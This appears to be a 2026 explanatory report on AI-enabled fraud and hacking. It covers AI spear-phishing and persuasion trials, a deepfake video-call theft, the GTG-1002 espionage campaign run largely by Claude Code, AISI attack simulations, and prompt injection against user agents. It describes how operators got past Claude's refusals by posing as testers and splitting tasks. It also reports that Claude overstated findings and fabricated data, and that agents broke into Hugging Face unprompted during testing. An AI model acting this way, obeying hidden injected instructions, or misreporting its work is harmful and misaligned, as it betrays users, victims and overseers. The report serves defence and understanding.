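But 54% of such a small group is only 13 or 14 people, so the true click rates for AI and human experts could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote a single email about research jobs for their whole group, while the AI tool wrote a separate email for each person. The trial therefore shows that AI did about as well as one good human email aimed at students and researchers, but not how AI compares with a human who has studied each target.

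### A larger trial in 2026

Czybik and colleagues compared phishing emails written by people and by AI, using 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular training against phishing. For 100 of them, a senior researcher spent five minutes reading public information about each person and two minutes writing an email. For another 3,310, language models did this automatically with the same kind of information. The remaining employees received a generic email, written either by a person or by AI.

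The human's tailored emails drew clicks from 24.2% of recipients, and the AI's from 10.0%. The click rates for the two generic emails were 4.1% (human) and 3.7% (AI). The AI was therefore no better than the person at writing a generic scam and much worse at writing a tailored one, but its tailored emails still had more than twice the click rate of either generic email.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates the effect of tailoring, because most people who received generic emails had no public information online and may have differed in other ways. Among the few hundred recipients of generic emails who did have such information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the group. Compared with the rate for people like them, tailoring seems to come closer to doubling the click rate.

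Other features of the trial probably lowered the success rate. The researchers used small models that they could run on their own hardware, and in an informal test ChatGPT produced better profiles. They also had to warn employees that a phishing exercise was coming. A criminal with a leading model and unsuspecting targets would probably do better than 10%.

### What a click costs

Even if AI emails are worse than the best human ones, they may be so much cheaper that criminals prefer them. The journal version of the first trial, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), contains the figures for a calculation:

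cost per click = (hours per email × hourly wage + other costs) ÷ click rate

Heiding and colleagues assume that an expert's email takes 30 minutes and an AI email takes one minute, with other costs of one cent for the expert's email and five cents for the AI email. At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, the expert's email costs $17.29, or $31.89 per click at a click rate of 54.2%. The AI email costs 63 cents, or $1.16 per click. The table repeats the calculation at $2.25 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues give as the global average wage, and applies both wages to the human emails in the German trial.

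| Method | Click rate | Cost per click, US wage | Cost per click, global wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert (Heiding) | 54.2% | $31.89 | $2.09 |
| AI alone (Heiding) | 53.8% | $1.16 | $0.16 |
| Human, tailored (Czybik) | 24.2% | $16.66 | $1.08 |
| AI, tailored (Czybik) | 10.0% | $0.30 | $0.30 |

AI is cheaper in every comparison, by a factor of between about 4 and 55. The saving is smallest where labour is cheap.

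Heiding and colleagues had no good figure for how many clicks on phishing links lead to a payment, so they used the median rate from online marketing, 2.35%, and assumed that each success brings in $136. On those assumptions, an expert working by hand at an American wage spends about $1,357 for every victim who pays, and would earn more in an ordinary job. With AI, the cost is about $50. At the global wage, the cost is $89 by hand and $7 with AI, so tailored phishing was already modestly profitable and AI makes it far more so.

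The calculation overstates AI's savings because it counts 30 minutes of the expert's time for every email, although the same email went to the whole group. If the half-hour is spread over 25 recipients, the expert's cost per click at the American wage falls to about $1.30, almost the same as AI's. AI saves a lot of money only when each target needs a different message, which Heiding and colleagues expect with bigger and more varied audiences. They also estimate that building the AI tool would cost $16,120. At the global wage and the median payment rate, a criminal would need 9,878 targets to recover that cost.

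AI's main effect on phishing is therefore to reduce the skilled work needed to tailor each message. This lets criminals send more tailored messages, which would increase the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm. Neither trial can measure how large that increase will be.

### Persuasion in conversation

A phishing email needs only one click, but many frauds and some propaganda depend on a longer exchange. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 written conversations.

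In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group talked to a chatbot about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference from that group.

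The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points. Among participants who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

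AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from its speed. AI replied with an average of 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). They also found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell when a partner was making false claims. Checking sources is also harder when about 37 claims arrive in a quarter of an hour.

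In a further experiment with real money, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

### What a paid experiment can show

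These results show that AI can be very persuasive once someone is reading and replying, which Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour to do. Most people would normally close the chat, and the researchers acknowledge that such long conversations are difficult to arrange outside a paid survey. They add that the number of people a campaign reaches often matters more than how persuasive each message is.

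The donations came out of a £1 bonus that participants had just received, which is far easier to give up than savings. The canvassers could only type, so the experiment gives little evidence of how persuasive they would be face to face. Friends and relatives may be harder for AI to out-persuade than strangers, because people already trust them.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation is unlikely to change many people's politics for long, though nobody has established what repeated conversations would do.

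It matters less for fraud that persuasion fades, because a victim only has to stay convinced until the money has gone. Researchers have to pay people to take part in their experiments, but people who think they have met a partner or a financial adviser online may willingly write to that person for weeks. Criminals used to need a worker for each conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect AI to remove that limit. Their experiments didn't test scams, so any claim about how well AI would do in one is an inference.

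### A video call with fake colleagues

AI can also imitate a particular person's voice or face. In early 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

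Criminals had impersonated executives by email for years. An FBI list of crimes gives losses of $3 billion in 2025 for "business email compromise", which includes this trick. The Hong Kong case was new because the employee distrusted an unsolicited message, as the usual advice recommends, but then accepted the sight of familiar faces as confirmation. That check would have been sensible until recently, but AI had made it unreliable, which made the crime harder to detect.

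### What the fraud figures can separate

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects reports of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) is the latest annual edition and the first with a section on AI. According to PPC Land, people filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. People mentioned AI in 22,364 of those complaints, which covered losses of more than $893 million.

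That is about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. Total losses rose by roughly $4.3 billion in a year, and AI-related losses would explain only about a fifth of that increase even if none of them would have happened without AI. Taken at face value, the figures support the sceptic, since most online fraud apparently still does not involve AI.

But the count depends on what victims notice and report. Somebody who loses money to a fluent email usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI accepts the AI figures may be too low. A complaint could also mention AI because the fraudster was selling a bogus AI investment, in which case AI may have played no part in the deception.

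The average loss in complaints that mention AI was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes scams more lucrative, because about 70% of the AI-related losses ($632 million) came from investment scams, which tend to cause large losses even without AI. The official figures can't separate AI-enabled fraud from other fraud, or measure how much AI-enabled fraud would have happened without AI.

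### Which anti-scam advice still works

Spelling mistakes used to expose many scam messages, but looking for them no longer helps much. In the 2024 trial, participants found the presentation of the AI emails as trustworthy as that of the experts' email. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of emails tailored with social media data, people rated AI-written messages as less suspicious than samples of real phishing.

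Personal details are now a poor reason to trust a message, because a stranger can find out about someone's research or employer with less effort than before. About 40% of the people in Heiding and colleagues' AI groups who explained their reactions said that personalisation had increased their trust.

Checking the sender's address still catches some scams. In the 2024 trial, the address was the most common reason for suspicion, because the researchers had to send from a domain of their own. This check fails when criminals take over a real account.

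Advice to remove personal information from the web is less well supported than it seems, and hiding a few details would not necessarily make someone safer. Czybik and colleagues found public information linked to about half of the university's email addresses, and many employees need to be easy to find. The people with the most information online were the least likely to click on an AI-written email. They may have been more careful, or the models may have made poor use of long profiles.

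Training seems to help more with familiar scams than with new ones. Two generic exercises at the German university in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. The generic emails in the later trial drew slightly fewer clicks, perhaps because employees had learned from the earlier exercises. After the same training, 10% of recipients still clicked on AI-tailored emails.

Software filters are another defence, and Kapoor and colleagues counted on them to stop scams whether a person or an AI wrote the message. The university's commercial filter, which the researchers had set to let all the trial emails through, flagged one of the 3,949 it checked. Language models may do better. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could be as high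 as 15%, which would make a filter unusable.

Some precautions still help after a scam message has fooled someone. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to get into an account. This can't stop a victim who has decided to send money.

Calling back on a known number is the best of the old advice, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a fake. A parent who hears a child's voice begging for money can hang up and ring the child. The Arup employee could have called the finance chief before making the first transfer. The number must come from somewhere other than the suspicious message, and the person has to pause long enough to call. The FBI's slogan for pausing, quoted in Banner Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI scams bilk Americans of billions* (2026), is "Take a Beat". None of these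 trials measured how often people do call back, so the case for it is based on how the fraud works.

Calling back helps only when the criminal is impersonating someone the victim can reach. In many investment and romance scams, the victim knows the other person only through the conversation, and calling the number they gave reaches the fraudster. Investment scams cost Americans $8.6 billion in 2025, more than any other type on the FBI's list. The victim needs to consult somebody outside the conversation, such as a relative, a bank or a financial regulator. This advice is not new, but it is harder to follow when a patient and persuasive correspondent can reply at any hour.

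## An espionage campaign carried out largely by an AI agent

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had handed over most of an espionage operation to Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. By contrast, a fraudster who has a model write his emails still runs the fraud himself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic believed the operation was the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention.

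Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, though some coverage reported 30 breaches. People chose every target, so the campaign was misuse, unlike the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out during testing without anyone telling them to.

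### What the AI did and what people did

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on tasks of an intrusion, and that people did the rest. The shares varied by stage:

| Stage | The operators | The AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Made the choice and started each run | Almost nothing |
| Surveying the target's systems | Gave general direction | Nearly everything, on several targets at once |
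| Finding and testing weaknesses | Approved the move to a real attack | The search and the tests |
| Collecting logins and spreading through the network | Approved access to the most sensitive systems | Most of the work |
| Taking data | Approved what to keep | Extracted the data and sorted it by intelligence value |
| Keeping records | Nothing | Everything |

In its shorter summary of the campaign, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per target. The full report gives times for two examples. In one, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In the other, the agent searched a database for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. In both examples, the operator contributed at most a seventh of the combined time.

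These shares leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had to build the software that gave Claude its tasks and collected the results, which he called the hardest part of the system. He also estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. That fits the top of Anthropic's range, since people who do a tenth of the work can get through ten times as much, but both figures come from Anthropic.

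Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by posing as a security firm that was testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained logins that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

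Plausible errors also misled novices in the laboratory trial, where a mistake could waste days of work before anyone noticed. A hacker can usually find out within seconds whether a login works, so false claims probably slowed GTG-1002 less than they would slow someone working with living cells.

### What the critics doubted

Many security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as internet addresses and files) that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have accessed their systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately with companies and research laboratories, but outsiders still could not verify Anthropic's account of the campaign. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* points out that Anthropic did not name any of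 the hacking tools involved.

There were also reasons to be wary of Anthropic's claims in particular. The day after the announcement, the company corrected a claim in its summary that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. The Stack also notes that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief had to back away from a claim that a Claude model could identify complex security flaws, after a researcher showed that the model had apparently invented the flaw in question.

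Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic sells a closed model and benefits if people think it is powerful. But Meta gave its own models away and had the opposite interest. Anthropic also made some embarrassing admissions, including that its safeguards had failed and that its product had fabricated results. Its conflict of interest is a good reason to want outside evidence, but does not show that its account is false.

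The case against China is harder to judge. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers, and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The working hours are weak evidence, because many people share a time zone. The overlaps would be stronger evidence, but Klein said he could not disclose everything.

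Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model, where it was likely to be caught, when it could have built something in-house. She suggested the hackers wanted to be seen. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, according to the Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (roughly, "Let's remember who did what").

The most important objection for a comparison with ordinary internet use is that the tools were familiar. Beaumont described the techniques as "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic also says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software that security testers already use. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had truly accelerated and which could have been done with standard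 tools. Anthropic offered no comparison that would show this.

The use of familiar tools is good evidence that this was not a new kind of attack, but AI may still have increased the danger. Free software needs skilled people to run it, and they are scarce. If one operator can use AI to do what used to take ten, a group of the same size can attack far more organisations. The harm would grow through the number of attempts, as with phishing.

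### What has come out since

No outside investigator seems to have published confirmation of the GTG-1002 campaign, and the later details also come from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds that the group had breached government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It also compares the group with other malicious users, drawing on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026.

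GTG-1002 used 30 catalogued hacking techniques, about the same number as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk. Guru and colleagues found that it differed from them in how the agent linked the stages of an attack and chose its next steps. This supports the critics' view of the tools and Anthropic's view of the automation. The campaign was also unusual. About two thirds of the 832 accounts had used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a network after breaking in.

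Such automation had apparently spread by September 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state spies to lone individuals, had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A Russian-speaking spy had AI agents check whether security products were detecting his malicious software, and rebuild it when they were. Such rebuilding weakens Beaumont's reassurance that detections already exist. Anthropic first claimed high confidence that GTG-1002 was state-sponsored, but now describes it only as "suspected" state-sponsored.

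The evidence was better this time. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several campaigns, and that security experts largely applauded. Microsoft had already described part of the Russian operation in July, so there is outside evidence that the attack took place, though only Anthropic could see how much of it Claude had done. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and, as Martin points out, gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse, so the cases show what some attackers can do but not how often it happens.

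### The comparison with bug-finding tools

Even if AI makes attackers more productive, defenders may gain as much or more. Sayash Kapoor, who led the 2024 work on marginal risk, and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan make this case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare language models with two older kinds of software, fuzzers and symbolic execution engines. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which make it fail. A symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would send a program down each of its possible paths.

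For years, such tools have found flaws on a scale no unaided person could match, and anyone, including criminals, could download them. Kapoor and Narayanan give several reasons why they nevertheless became core tools of defence. Defenders had the same tools, paid for much of their development, and had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Defenders can also repair the flaws they find, which makes those flaws useless to every attacker. Language models add to tools that were already far better than people at finding flaws, so Kapoor and Narayanan ask why the next improvement should require extraordinary measures if society absorbed the earlier ones.

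They expect the change to cause some harm. They recall that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a time, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They think AI may upset it again, putting schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

Some recent evidence supports their view. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, spent two weeks using leading models to look for weaknesses in a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems. An organisation with its own engineers can evidently benefit from these models in the way Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

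But a fuzzer only finds flaws. A skilled person then has to turn the flaw into an attack, move through an unfamiliar network and recognise which files are worth stealing. GTG-1002's agent did much of that as well. Defenders can have an agent rehearse an attack on their own network, but this helps only if somebody acts on the findings, and a small hospital may have nobody to do so. The history of bug-finding tools is therefore a good guide to how AI will affect the makers of well-maintained software, but a poorer one for organisations that already struggle to install updates.

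### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI has measured how well models carry out a whole attack. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would take 20 hours to complete them all.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 model, completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. No model had done so before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

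A month later, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. Luck could easily explain a difference between three successes and six with only ten attempts each. However, in three of ten attempts the newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, so the improvement is probably real.

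Models have also improved quickly on shorter tests. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exact pace is uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete almost all of them.

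The simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones. AISI lists several differences:

- The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to break in.
- Nobody is watching the network or trying to throw the attacker out.
- There is no defensive software of the kind that many companies run.
- The model loses nothing by doing things that would set off an alarm.

The last three matter most for an agent that works quickly and makes mistakes. On a real network, a burst of failed logins could alert someone who then cuts off access at the tenth step, preventing the other 22. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. GTG-1002, using weaker models, breached a handful of about 30 targets, which also suggests that many real organisations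 are harder to defeat.

The tests may also understate what models can do. AISI limited how much text the models could process in each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A model that takes over three in every ten weakly defended networks is also useful to a criminal who can try hundreds, because the criminal does not need to succeed against any particular company.

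In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The rating is again a company's judgement of its own product. It is also little guide to who will benefit, since a model that is good at breaking into systems may be equally good at finding flaws to repair.

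In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that the marginal risk in finding software flaws was low, assuming a steady balance between attack and defence. These results weaken that judgement. Models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks at the time, and they have since become far more capable. The assumption may still turn out to be right, since a test without defenders measures only what attackers can do.

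### How far behind the open models are

Closed models such as Claude run on their developers' computers, where the developers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and ban accounts. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 this way. If the group had run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own machines, no AI company would have seen the campaign or been able to stop it.

It therefore matters how soon open-weight models can do what closed ones do. In tests during 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models on cyber tasks. AISI has since found a narrower gap in a comparison covering progress up to February 2026. It cautions that this result does not predict whether open models will match the later jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the 2025 lag held for those jumps too, open models would match the April 2026 Mythos Preview between October 2026 and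 February 2027.

Those who want to restrict access to the most capable models can point out that this lag gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before criminals have equally good tools. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a delay of a few months cannot be the main defence, and that the urgent task is to strengthen the systems that attackers will reach anyway. Both points depend on how quickly defenders act, since a six-month delay helps a company that installs updates within a week but does little for a hospital that takes a year.

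Open models also help defenders. An organisation too small to get early access to a restricted model can download an open one and test its own systems, without a safety filter mistaking the tests for an attack and blocking them. It still needs someone who can use the model and fix the flaws it finds.

### Whether updates and strong passwords still protect people

Ordinary precautions remain useful because AI has mostly sped up attacks on old weaknesses. Martin reports that phishing, stolen logins, exposed services and software flaws are still central to successful hacks. Daniel Card, a security professional quoted by The Stack, complained that most organisations cannot patch the servers they know about or stop people from choosing terrible passwords. Attackers were already defeating these organisations with simple scripts. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised installing security updates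 regularly, controlling access and keeping good logs.

Updates have become more urgent, however. Once a software maker releases an update, attackers can study what changed and target people who have not installed it. To use invented numbers, suppose attackers need 30 days to do this and a user installs updates after 14. The user is safe from that flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days, the same user would be exposed for 11 days. Anthropic lists exploiting flaws before users install updates among the things that criminals now use AI for. Automatic updates are the obvious answer, except on old phones and routers that no longer receive them.

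A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no update fixes it. One Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic investigated had Claude continuously search the software of network equipment, and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If defenders find such flaws first, users only need to accept updates to become safer, but if attackers do, careful users are as exposed as careless ones until somebody notices.

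The criminals in Anthropic's later cases mostly stole logins instead of guessing them, so using a different password for every account is more useful than making passwords hard to guess. A thief who steals one password then gets into only one account. A second proof of identity at login also helps against stolen passwords. It doesn't help if the thief steals a session token, the data that keeps someone logged in, because the website then treats the thief as someone who has already passed the check.

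Backups are still worth keeping, but the French-speaking activist altered one victim's so that restoring them would let him back in.

None of these habits protects information that other people hold. GTG-1002 targeted companies and government agencies, and ordinary users could not have prevented it. In one of the later cases, criminals who had used Claude got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. Updating their phones and using strong passwords did not protect passengers from that breach.

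## Hidden instructions that turn a user's AI agent against the user

A thief who wants to read someone's email normally needs the password or has to trick the owner into helping. If the owner has connected an AI agent to the mailbox, the thief may only need to write something the agent will read. In this kind of attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an AI system follows them as if its user had given them.

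A harmless example has four steps:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise an article about growing tomatoes.
2. The agent's software downloads the page and puts its text into one long prompt, together with the user's request and the developer's standing instructions.
3. The page contains a sentence addressed to AI agents, in white letters on a white background, asking them to mention that basil is the best herb.
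4. The model produces a summary that ends by praising basil. The user never saw the sentence and assumes that the praise came from the article's author.

An agent that can only read pages and write summaries can do little worse than mislead its user. If it can also open the user's mailbox and send messages, an attacker could use a similar sentence to tell it to forward private emails. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes a 2026 report by Menlo, which found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

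### Why databases can be protected and language models can't

Databases once had a similar weakness. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, explains why the old cure doesn't work for language models. (The NCSC doesn't disclose most of its staff's surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.)

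Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A badly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a search box straight into an SQL command, so a visitor who types part of a command can read or change the records. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program fixes the command in advance and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value to look up, even if it contains SQL.

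A language model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. It has no separate channel for data, so the request for a summary and the sentence about basil arrive together, and nothing in the mechanism makes only the first a command. Developers can label outside material as data, train models to prioritize the user's instructions, or scan for suspicious passages. David C thinks such measures can make attacks harder but impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks. He is particularly wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

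He prefers to think of an AI agent as a confused deputy, a privileged program that people without its privileges can trick into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and sees a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He therefore advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed and to plan for whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

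The history of SQL injection is only partly reassuring. Attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on databases without protecting them, and it took a decade of leaks before better defaults made them rare. Those defaults relied on a separation between commands and data that language models lack.

### What 303 people noticed

Users might still protect themselves if they could tell when someone had tampered with an agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 303 people recruited online. Almost nine in ten had a degree, and 39% worked in technical jobs. Each participant completed three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, planning a trip or answering email, without knowing the study was about security.

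The researchers had compromised every agent. One added $10 to the price of a taxi firm's competitor, and another sent personal information to a stranger and then deleted the evidence. The researchers class five of the nine attacks as prompt injection and the other four as tampering with an agent's memory or tools. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the attacks worked 98.9% of the time in advance tests. The experiment therefore measures what people notice once an attack has succeeded, not how often attacks succeed.

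After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack. To identify it, a participant also had to describe correctly what had gone wrong. Among people who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, the rates were 8.6% for perceiving the attack and 2.7% for identifying it. Before the experiment, 75.3% of all participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but they did no better than the rest.

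The paper's abstract gives 8.6% as a share of participants, but the figure fits a share of attacks. The 183 people in the disclaimer group faced three attacks each, and 47 out of 549 attacks is 8.6%, whereas no whole number of people out of 183 gives that figure. Across all three groups, which saw different warnings, participants perceived 14.1% of attacks. The paper also classes 85 of the 303 people (28%) as having perceived an attack, presumably at least one of their three, which means almost three quarters perceived none.

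Some attacks were hard to notice. A traveller could discover that the competitor's fare had been quoted $10 too high only by looking it up elsewhere. The lack of a comparison group with agents that worked normally may also have inflated the rates, since some people might have answered "unsure" about those agents too.

In the disclaimer group, technical experts noticed slightly fewer attacks than other participants did (6.8% against 9.6%). When an agent recommended a malicious piece of software, none of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of an agent's work and assume the process behind it is sound. But the overall difference is roughly 14 attacks out of 207 against 33 out of 342, which could easily be chance, and the researchers gave the software tasks mainly to people with relevant backgrounds. The results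 are better evidence that expertise doesn't protect people than that it makes them more vulnerable.

### Which warnings worked

The other two groups saw stronger warnings. A reminder beside every reply raised the share of attacks people perceived to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the task whenever the output was suspicious raised it to 25%. People who saw the alert correctly identified 17.2% of attacks. Only 24% of the disclaimer group remembered seeing the disclaimer.

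The alert helped most when checking was easy. It raised the share of people who noticed the attack from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in trip planning and from 9.3% to 15% in email. A real product could show such an alert only if it recognised that something was wrong, which is hard. Some people who missed the attack despite a warning trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warning as a sign that the system was well made.

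### Why habits from phishing don't carry over

People who receive an unexpected email from a stranger have a reason to ask whether it is safe. Li and colleagues argue that when people delegate a task, they instead ask whether it is done. The attacker also deceives the agent without ever contacting the user, who receives the result from an assistant they chose and instructed.

The participants' comments fit this explanation. One said he missed the warnings because he was "more focused on solving problems", and another had checked the first few results and trusted the rest. The study had no phishing test for comparison, so it doesn't establish how much worse people are at spotting a compromised agent than a fraudulent email. But a careful reader can examine a phishing email's sender and links, whereas a user who gets a summary of 20 web pages may never look at the page that contained the hidden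 instruction.

### How often the attacks succeed

David C argues that no defence can be complete, but this doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. Developers have measured that by having people or programs attack their models repeatedly. Anthropic has published the most detailed results. VentureBeat reported those for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figure for Opus 5. The safeguards in the table are protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

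| Model (2026) | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser, before safeguards | About 31% |
| Opus 5 (July) | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

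The rows come from different tests, so they don't show a single trend. Opus 4.6 also resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, which suggests that the setting matters as much as the model. An agent that works through a browser encounters far more material from strangers than one that edits a few files.

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 scenarios, which is remarkable, especially since OpenAI had conceded only the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. But the sample is small, so even if the scenarios were typical of the web, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

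Good scores may also mean that a test has become too easy. OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models scored near the maximum on the commonly used tests, so it trained a model to invent stronger attacks. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks hidden in outside material, so almost 3% worked. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* to have successfully attacked leading models from every developer, though it has a commercial interest in finding them vulnerable.

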